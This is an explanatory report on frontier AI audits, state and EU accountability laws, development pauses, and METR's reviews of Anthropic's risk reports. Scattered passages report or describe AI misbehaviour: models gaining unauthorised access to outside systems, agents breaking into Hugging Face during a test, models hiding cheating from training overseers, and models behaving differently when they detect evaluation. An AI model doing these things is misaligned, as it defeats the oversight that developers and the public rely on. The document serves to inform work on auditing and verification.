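# Third-party audits, accountability rules and development pauses as responses to AI risk

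## What audits, accountability rules and pauses are

Third-party audits, accountability rules and development pauses are responses to the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In an audit, an outside body examines an AI company and reports whether its safety claims are true or whether it meets a given standard. An accountability rule makes a company answerable for its conduct, for example by requiring it to publish its safety policy or report serious accidents. A pause temporarily stops a defined part of AI development. The debate is mainly about the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies, known as frontier developers, include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta.

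A frontier developer knows how it trained a model, which tests it ran and what went wrong in them. A customer, an insurer or a regulator mostly knows what the developer chose to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. Several of its 48 authors work for organisations that test AI models and so have an interest in the demand for such work. Some secrecy is justified. A detailed account of how a model might help someone build a biological weapon could itself help that person, and a company that explains its safeguards in full makes them easier to break. Publication can therefore give outsiders only part of what the developer knows.

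Commercial pressure makes the gap matter more. A company that competes on capability, speed and market share also decides when its own system is too dangerous to release. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. This pressure can distort a decision even if nobody lies. Competition adds to the difficulty because precautions cost money, and buyers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one that makes the same claims but spends less.

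### Assessment, evaluation, verification and audit

Who checks a company's yearly accounts affects who can rely on the result. The finance department adds up the figures and looks for mistakes, which is an internal check. A large customer may ask to see the books before it signs a long contract, and it keeps what it learns to itself. The only third-party check comes from an accounting firm with no stake in the business, which examines the records and signs an opinion that shareholders, lenders and tax officials can all rely on.

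An AI developer's own safety team can see nearly everything, but its judgments are less credible because it works for the company whose product it is assessing. Outside researchers don't have that conflict of interest, but most of them work from public documents and public products. Brundage and colleagues note that when developers give outsiders more access, they usually do so through private contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

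Their paper defines the terms for this work more precisely than everyday use does, and its definitions also apply to financial accounts. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or an organisation, such as counting the stock in a warehouse or finding out how often a model gives working instructions for a cyberattack. Verification confirms whether a particular claim is true, for example that the cash balance in the accounts matches the bank's record, or that a training run used as much computing power as the developer stated. Assessment covers either or both. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards.

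By that definition, much outside testing of AI is not an audit. A research group that puts a thousand dangerous questions to a public chatbot has evaluated the chatbot, but it has not learned whether the company followed its own release procedure or is running a more dangerous version internally.

The comparison with financial audits is also limited. Accountants work from long-established standards, but Brundage and colleagues concede that an AI audit is worth little without meaningful safety standards and strong reasons to comply with them. Audits also differ in how much the auditor takes on trust, and Brundage and colleagues grade this on four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and at level 4 the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They do not think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet.

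### Accountability requirements in California and New York

Audits are one of several accountability requirements, and two American states have written most of the others into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

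Both laws are based on a published safety framework, which is a developer's written policy on which dangers it tests for, what level of danger makes it act, and what it then does. Under the final New York text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. But the developer chooses the thresholds, so a modest framework is easier to comply with than an ambitious one. The developer may also change the thresholds if it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days.

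In New York, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, including its intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, for which the Act sets a threshold of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must disclose how far third-party evaluators took part, although outside evaluation is optional. A ban on materially false or misleading statements makes these documents enforceable, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details but must keep the full text for five years.

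Incident reporting rules require companies to report facts they might prefer to keep private, but the rules cover less than their name suggests. In New York, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) is reportable in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury. Companies send their reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but the public will get an anonymised summary once a year, starting in 2028.

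Whistleblower laws protect employees who disclose information that mandatory reports don't require. California bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose catastrophic risks or breaches of the law, and lets those employees bring their own lawsuits. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the protection extends to staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who discovered a hazard would seem not to be covered.

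Liability makes a company pay for harm it has caused. Neither state's law gives injured people a new right to sue, but New York's leaves existing legal duties intact, so ordinary negligence claims remain possible. Courts have not settled what counts as reasonable care in developing a frontier model. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help here, because a company or its customers could point to an independent examination done before the harm.

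| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 computing operations in training | Same |
| "Large" developer | Yearly revenue above $500 million, with affiliates | Same |
| Safety framework | Large developers publish it and review it yearly | Same |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; more detail from large ones | Same |
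| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report within 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Risks from internal use | Large developers send the state a summary, normally every three months | Same |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation; covered employees may sue | No section in the Act |
| Outside audit | No duty | No duty |
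| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### How the RAISE Act lost its audit duty

New York's law began as New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a bill that Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced on 27 March 2025. It would have required each large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The auditor would have read unredacted documents, listed any breaches, assessed the company's internal controls and signed the report. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full report on request. The bill would also have protected employees and contractors who raised concerns.

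The audit duty survived the first revision of the bill, which the New York State Senate printed on 3 June. Six days later it was removed, together with the whistleblower section, and the legislature passed the bill without either on 12 June, according to the bill history at Open States and the passed text from the New York State Senate. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) attributes the removal of the audit to concerns about its cost and effectiveness. The office of Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, thought New York labour law already covered most of the conduct in the whistleblower section. Within days, California's working group on frontier AI recommended third-party audits in its final report, but MultiState later noted that California did not adopt them either.

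The legislature dropped the audit duty six months before the governor negotiated her own changes. City & State New York (2025) called her proposal a complete rewrite, which legislative leaders strengthened somewhat before she signed. The maximum penalties fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. But the final law added regular summaries of risk from internal use and the office that receives them.

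Gounardes has since tried to bring the audit back. New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which he introduced on 15 May 2026, would require a yearly report from a "third party verifier" on whether a large developer had followed its framework and whether its public statements matched the findings. The verifier's payment could not depend on the result, the verifier and developer could not hold a financial stake in each other, and from 2029 only state-accredited verifiers could do the work. A bill with the same title appeared in the New York State Assembly (2026) on 29 July. The Senate bill had not moved beyond its first committee by July, according to FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026).

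### Pauses, conditional pauses and pacing

Under either law, a developer that files the required documents and keeps its commitments may continue training and releasing models as fast as it likes. A pause would temporarily remove that freedom. People use the word "pause" for proposals that differ widely in what stops, what triggers the halt, how long it lasts, who verifies it, and what ends it.

A pause could apply to training, release, or internal use. A pause on releases alone would still let a developer train stronger models and use them internally. A pause on training runs above 10^26 operations would not affect smaller runs or improvements that do not need a large run.

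A development pause may start immediately, as proposed in the 2023 open letter that called for at least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4, or it may start after an event such as a bad test result. A fixed-length pause is predictable but can end before the safety work is done, while an open-ended one may become a ban that nobody voted for.

Pauses, like audits, require verification in the sense above. If a developer says it has stopped large training runs, someone has to confirm how much computing power it is using and for what. Otherwise, each company has only its rivals' word that they have stopped too. If a pause lasts until a condition is met, such as "until the safeguards hold", rather than until a set date, someone also has to verify that the condition has been met.

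The RAISE Act once contained something close to a pause. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying any frontier model whose deployment posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least a hundred deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damages. Deployment included the company's own use of the model but not training or testing. The ban would have lasted as long as the risk did, but the text gave no test for when the risk had fallen far enough. In the earlier March version, the yearly auditor would have checked compliance with the ban. Under the June version, the developer would first judge its own compliance, and the attorney general could go to court for a penalty or an injunction. The March 2026 amendments removed the ban.

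That provision resembles a conditional pause, which begins when a stated danger sign appears and ends when stated safeguards are shown to be in place. A plain pause begins without waiting for a sign. Pacing means deliberately slowing development without stopping it. Suppose a developer plans to quadruple the computing power it uses each year. Under a six-month pause, it would start no run above an agreed size during those months. Under a conditional pause, it would keep to its plan unless, say, a model proved able to break into well-defended networks, and would then stop until it could show that it had that ability under control. Under a pacing agreement, it might only double its computing power each year. Each arrangement requires different evidence, and the conditional pause requires the most because someone must judge both the danger sign and the remedy.

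Audits and pauses both gained prominence in 2026 because AI risks had become real while the means of checking them were still immature. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that since SB 53 passed, models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases; in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test. The report describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois respond by collecting evidence first. Supporters of audits want independent people to examine that evidence, and the companies behind it, before more harm occurs. Supporters of a pause doubt that the examiners can keep up, and the possibility that AI systems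 will take over AI research, which the report also raises, strengthens that doubt.

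## How an audit of an AI developer is carried out

Frontier AI auditing has no settled procedure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use AI internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the process as having "no established template". Brundage and colleagues have proposed a full procedure, and METR's published reviews of Anthropic's safety claims show how much of it is already in use. METR calls them reviews rather than audits, and several cover only one section of a company report.

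### Agreeing the scope and criteria

The auditor and the company first agree on which models, risks and parts of the company the audit will cover. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four groups of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour by the AI system; theft of models or user data; and social harms, such as addiction to AI. Under their proposal, auditors would judge the company against its own safety policies, the law and the industry's best practice. Checking only the safety policies would favour companies whose policies are undemanding.

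The developer and the auditor also have to agree on how much freedom the auditor has. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to change the scope if they find something unexpected. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier model developers, describes an arrangement in its 2025 report on third-party assessment where the developer decides when to bring assessors in and how deeply they look.

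According to the Forum, developers use outside assessors for three purposes. In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's own tests and reasoning. In robustness work, the assessor uses its own methods, which can include trying to break the model's safeguards. In supplementation, the assessor provides expertise or extra staff for the developer's own testing. Supplementation gives the public little assurance because nobody independent checks the developer's conclusions, yet the developer could truthfully report that outside experts took part in its testing.

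### Why the auditor examines the whole company

Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine a company's computing hardware and its governance, meaning who makes safety decisions and how, as well as its models. They call it an abstraction error to test one component and treat the result as an assessment of the whole. For example, tests of a public model cannot show whether its weights are on a poorly protected server or whether a manager overruled the safety team to meet a launch date.

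Internal use needs particular attention because a company may keep its most capable models for its own staff. When METR investigated Anthropic in autumn 2026, unreleased models were behind the recent speed-up in the company's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* An auditor who tested only Anthropic's public products would have missed them. The July break-in at Hugging Face also happened during a test, not in a product customers were using. METR wants regular outside assessment of internal use throughout the industry.

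An audit should cover information security because someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The auditor's findings about those safeguards would not apply to the stolen copy.

### Turning company statements into checkable claims

AI developers rarely make structured, standardised claims about safety that an auditor could clearly prove or disprove. Researchers also lack settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. For these reasons, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Developers publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as intended, but Cotra says it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well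 on those benchmarks.

An auditor therefore first has to make the developer's claims specific enough to test. "Our model is safe" is too vague. The Frontier Model Forum's example, "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development", is better, but it still leaves open who is asking for help, how much help counts as meaningful, and which test result would prove the claim wrong. In what the Forum calls a holistic review, the assessor writes down the claim, the evidence for it, the assumptions behind it and the conditions under which it holds, and then looks for gaps in the reasoning. A common fault is to treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

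Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive the people overseeing them, published its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* on 30 September 2026. The principles set out a framework for evaluators who work inside a developer, built around claim-based assessments with public reports. In these assessments, the assessor takes safety claims one at a time, works out what evidence would support or undermine each, and reports how well each is supported. Apollo applied this approach to scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, and Apollo named four claims that any safety case on scheming must make. OpenAI similarly recommends that evaluation reports specify which claim a test was designed to support.

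This approach makes it harder to stretch a conclusion beyond its evidence. A reader can see, for instance, that an assessor confirmed a claim about cyberattacks and examined nothing about biology. But the developer often writes the claims, and an assessor who checks only those may miss a danger the developer left out. The assessor therefore also needs the freedom to add claims or run independent tests.

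### What each kind of access allows

The access a company grants limits what an auditor can conclude. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes black-box access, in which the auditor can only query the model, from white-box access to the model's internals and "outside-the-box" access to documents and training information.

With black-box access, the auditor gives the model questions or tasks and examines its responses. This can show that a model is able to carry out a cyberattack, but not that it is unable to, because a model that fails the auditor's tasks might succeed at other tasks or in a different set-up. OpenAI points out that a model's performance also depends on its harness, the surrounding software that gives it tools, keeps track of information and helps it recover from mistakes. A capable model tested with a poor harness can fail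 the tasks and appear harmless.

Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that this "evaluation awareness" particularly undermines black-box tests for deception, because a model can behave differently in tests and in use. An auditor could then infer little from good test behaviour about what the model does for customers.

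An auditor with white-box access can inspect the model's weights and its internal calculations as it produces an answer. The auditor might look for signs that the model has detected that it is being tested, or retrain a copy to remove its safeguards and see what it can do without them. This access can support a stronger conclusion about the model's capabilities. But researchers still interpret the internal calculations imperfectly, so an auditor can't rule out deception just because they find no sign of it there.

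Training records show how the model came to behave as it does. Apollo Research proposes "training-run assessments", in which a third party could examine:

- saved versions of the model from different points in training;
- records of its attempts at training tasks;
- the tasks themselves, and the rewards it received for them;
- the example answers it learned from;
- how the developer responded to warning signs.

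Apollo argues that testing only the finished model will not be enough to assess scheming. If a model cheated halfway through training but not at the end, it may have stopped cheating or learned to hide it. Earlier versions of the model, and how the developer responded to the cheating, could help an auditor tell which. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it would benefit from demand for them, but the problem it describes is real.

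Auditors can use company documents and staff interviews to assess a developer's conduct, such as whether it followed its own release policy. But the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that documents describe how a safeguard is meant to work, which may not match how it works in practice.

Companies have good reasons to protect some of this material. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive items on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement. If material is too sensitive for that, an AI system could summarize or analyze it for the auditor. Anthropic has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants outside evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as the company does.

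### Gathering the evidence

An auditor can start by replicating tests the developer has already run, using the same prompts and scoring. Replicating every test is expensive, so auditors usually choose those with results that are surprising or close to a danger threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum, replication often reveals mistakes in how the developer ran a test, scoring methods that favour one outcome, or results that change when someone slightly rewords a prompt. Replication requires a nearly identical version of the model and a full record of the original procedure. Even then, the numbers won't match exactly, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

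The auditor also reviews the test's method, because replication cannot show whether the test was worth running. A quiz on dangerous germs may measure textbook biology rather than the ability to make a weapon, and a hacking exercise may measure skill at puzzles rather than at attacking real networks. A test can also be so hard that a model keeps failing it until the model is already dangerous. Reviewing only the design will miss errors in how the developer ran the test, so replication and method review work best together.

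An auditor can check claims about conduct by comparing policies, logs and interviews. If a developer's policy requires the safety team to approve every release, for example, the approval and launch records show whether approval came first. They do not show whether the team had time to read the test results or felt able to refuse, so the auditor would have to ask its members. If their accounts conflict with the records, the auditor can investigate further.

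### How much confidence a conclusion deserves

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. One might accept the company's spreadsheet of test results, while the other takes the results directly from the company's systems and reruns some of the tests. Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels to show readers this difference.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible in early 2026? |
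|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the properties of a particular AI system | Much of the information the company provides | Yes; the best of current practice |
| 2 | Risks across the company as well, using more non-public information | Less of what the company states | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Few assumptions, but the auditor cannot fully rule out significant deception | No |
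| 4 | The same range, with enough direct checking to rule out significant deception | Nothing that could hide significant deception | No |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the starting point for frontier AI in general and level 2 for the developers closest to the state of the art. The difference between levels 2 and 4 matters most if a company acts in bad faith. An auditor who depends on the company to choose the documents may catch an honest mistake but miss a deliberate omission.

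Each level costs more and takes longer than the one below, because the auditor checks more claims directly. METR's work gives some sense of the time involved. It spent just over seven weeks reviewing one section of an Anthropic report, using documents and correspondence. In the autumn, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how far AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026)

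### Correction, redaction, publication and follow-up

The company reads a draft of the audit before publication. Brundage and colleagues want the company to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. It can be hard to tell whether a company is doing one or the other. Pointing out a wrong date is a factual correction, but a company that says the auditor has taken a result out of context may be correcting an error or defending itself. If the auditor publishes what it changed and why, readers can judge whether the changes were justified.

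The company may also ask the auditor to redact details that would help attackers or competitors. Brundage and colleagues propose that the company's board and executives, and sometimes regulators, receive the full report, while everyone else gets a summary or redacted version. They want every report to follow the same structure, covering its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations.

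An audit can soon be out of date because a developer may change a model or its safeguards within days of the auditor's last test. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when they no longer hold. Auditors would periodically recheck things that change slowly, such as governance, and carry out extra reviews after a major release or serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover settings and model behaviour that can change from day to day.

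### METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports in which it argues for its own estimate of the danger from its models. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR examined the company's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It worked from an unredacted copy both times.

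METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) followed that spring. The section covered the danger that a model could do research by itself and so speed up work on dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI. Anthropic claimed that the risk of this leading to catastrophe was very low for Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model. METR did not review the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, and its findings did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model.

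METR identified five claims that Anthropic's argument depended on. Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, that AI research was a good early indicator for other fields, and that the overall risk was therefore low. For each claim, METR assessed whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly and reasoned well from it, and said whether it agreed.

METR mainly had access to documents. Anthropic provided an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for signs of faster AI research, the questions from a staff survey and details of how it followed up on the answers. METR also drew on material from its March review, including answers to more than two dozen questions. It ran no new tests for this review but had already measured how well Opus 4.6 handled long software tasks.

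The main dispute was over the survey. Opus 4.6 scored too highly on most of Anthropic's automated tests for them to be informative, so the company relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. METR therefore thought the survey could not establish that the risk was very low, even if everyone had answered honestly.

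METR also criticised the survey's framing. Staff read in the title and introduction that the company would use the results to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and the key question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". Five employees initially gave an answer other than the least worrying one. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either misunderstood the threshold or lowered their estimate of the model's abilities on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but noted that employees might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey.

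The correspondence also revealed a factual error. Anthropic had written that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. The other fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. The public could not have found this error from the report alone.

Anthropic had treated the model's inability to fully automate research as enough to show that the risk was low. Besides disagreeing about the survey, METR was unsure that this followed, because research could still accelerate enormously if AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

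Even so, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. It relied instead on its own measurements and on the fact that the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating a field of research. A model that a company uses only internally has no such record of public use, so the same method would have given a weaker result for it.

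The review began on 6 March, when Anthropic shared its supplementary evidence. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it sent two finished versions. The original reviewed the report as it stood, while the second took account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make, and so dropped the complaint about the miscounted survey answer. METR published both on 8 May and recommended that readers use the original (METR, 2026).

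Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. METR said it wanted to allow companies to redact future reviews but not veto their publication. It did not judge whether Anthropic had been right to leave the non-public evidence out of its report. For later surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an answer option such as "<1% chance". It also suggested tracking earlier signs of progress, such as how efficiently the company's training methods use computing power.

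### METR's reviews of the August 2026 Risk Report

METR next reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report, with very different levels of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could still veto publication but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

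The other review drew on the 11-week investigation. METR tested the claim in Anthropic's August report that its models had not reached a threshold the company had set. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the threshold is the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

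In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The disagreement has practical consequences because Anthropic had tied its security and monitoring plans to that threshold.

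METR had seen internal test scores and training data and had interviewed staff. The Indian Express reports that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR's own criticism of the February survey is a reason to treat that figure cautiously. Even if it is right, the company's overall progress may not have sped up as much as employees' individual tasks. The test scores are better evidence, although they cover only abilities that are easy to measure.

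METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a best estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers have to take the 80% estimate largely on trust, whereas readers of the February review could follow METR's objections to the survey question by question.

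## The case for audits required by law

Supporters of compulsory audits want every frontier developer to have regular outside audits, including those that would never ask for one. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage founded, takes this position, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The sponsors of a new Illinois law and of the main audit bill in the House of Representatives want to require audits of at least the larger developers, as does Andrew Gounardes in New York.

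### Why volunteers would not be enough

The argument starts from the fact that developers rightly keep some safety information secret, including the information that matters most. A law requiring them to publish more would not reveal it, so someone has to read it on the public's behalf.

A developer's own staff can assess the evidence about its AI's risks, but their employer gains from a reassuring answer. If a company rechecks unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones, its conclusions will be biased towards what it hoped to find. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessment could reduce such conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise.

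The argument so far supports audits but not a law requiring them, and voluntary audits might be enough. If customers treated the lack of an audit as a bad sign, the safest developer would commission one. The next safest would follow to avoid being grouped with the rest, and so on until only the worst had no audit.

Frontier AI does not fit that story well. An audit takes weeks of staff time, and a developer without one can plausibly say it is protecting its secrets. More importantly, most people hurt by an AI catastrophe would not be the developer's customers. A bank that buys an AI model wants to know whether it will leak account details, and has much less reason to pay for an assessment of biological weapons risk. Illinois governor JB Pritzker made a similar point when he signed his state's law, saying the alternative was to let a handful of companies evade accountability and push the costs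 onto ordinary people, the Daily Herald reported.

Voluntary audits may put the companies that accept them at a disadvantage. Suppose one developer invites an auditor, who delays a release by a month and publishes five weaknesses. A rival with twenty weaknesses invites nobody, releases on time and has no bad report to explain. The next year, the first developer has a reason to ask for a narrower audit or none. A law requiring both companies to be audited removes the rival's advantage. It can also settle matters that a volunteer would otherwise negotiate, such as whether the company may veto publication. Under California's scheme, developers choose whether to be audited.

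This reasoning is a good argument for outside audits of every company, but it doesn't show that the audits will find problems. Requiring audits by law also doesn't end secrecy, because the public still sees a redacted report and has to trust the auditor instead of the company.

### What the Illinois law requires

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act as closely following the California and New York laws, with an audit requirement as its most notable addition. Latham & Watkins (2026) calls this requirement the first of its kind.

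The duty applies to large frontier developers, defined by the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as in California and New York. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In its first year, these companies must register with the state, publish transparency reports and report serious incidents. From 1 January 2028, they must have a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. A company that grows into the category later has 90 days to comply.

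The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which sets duties much like New York's on safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and misleading statements.

The Act's text requires a narrower audit than the one National Law Review (2026) describes, which covers compliance with the whole Act. The rules on reporting incidents to the state and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit doesn't cover them. An auditor would look at how the company handles incidents only because the company's framework has to cover the subject.

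The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority.

The audit checks compliance with Section 10 and the company's own framework, not whether the company's models are safe. The framework must describe how the company sets danger thresholds and applies safeguards, but the Act sets no minimum for either. Suppose a framework requires the company to delay a release only if the model can guide a beginner through every step of making a biological weapon. The company could release a model that helps with most, but not all, of the steps, and the auditor could truthfully report full compliance.

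The ban on misleading statements gives the auditor one way to look beyond compliance with procedure. If a company publicly called a risk very low while its own tests indicated otherwise, the auditor could report a breach of Section 10. But, as in New York, the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would protect many optimistic judgments.

A compliance audit is still useful against a company that writes a good policy and ignores it. Illinois can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework, but without an audit the state would often have no way to find out.

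The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. As in New York, the developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe and justify what it removed. Officials can request access to the report, but the Act allows the same redactions in their version. That fits poorly with the case for audits, because the auditor may be the only outsider who reads the confidential findings. New York's original 2025 bill would have given the attorney general the full report on request. In Illinois, the company only has to keep an unredacted copy while the model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

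Only the attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is little for companies of this size. A developer can incur a penalty by failing to commission the audit, publish the report or follow its own framework. A critical report does not by itself stop the developer from releasing a model.

### External evaluation in the European Union

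The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce any "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It doesn't require an outsider to do the evaluation.

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to doing their own testing. A company can skip external evaluation if it shows that, for the risk in question, its model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. It can also skip it if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20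 business days, and could not appoint any. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is realistic while few organisations can do this work, but that is also when it weakens the duty most. The Code is also voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, while other companies must show this another way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, so the EU does not automatically require it to have an outside evaluation comparable to Illinois's yearly audit.

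The Commission can partly fill that gap. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models itself. It can do so to judge compliance when the developer's information is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model.

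These powers go further than anything in the Illinois Act. But the Commission chooses when to use them, so a developer that attracts no suspicion may never be evaluated. Illinois audits are less ambitious in what they examine, but they take place every year whether or not a developer is under suspicion.

### The federal bills

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to be audited twice a year. The auditors would have been independent verification organizations, private bodies certified by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The draft would also have overridden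 state laws on AI development for three years, and unions and consumer groups rejected it within hours.

The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills so that each could go to the relevant committee (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The audit provisions went into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July. The bill would require two kinds of audit, and the largest companies would need both.

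| | Illinois Act | FRONTIER Act: large developers | FRONTIER Act: very large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
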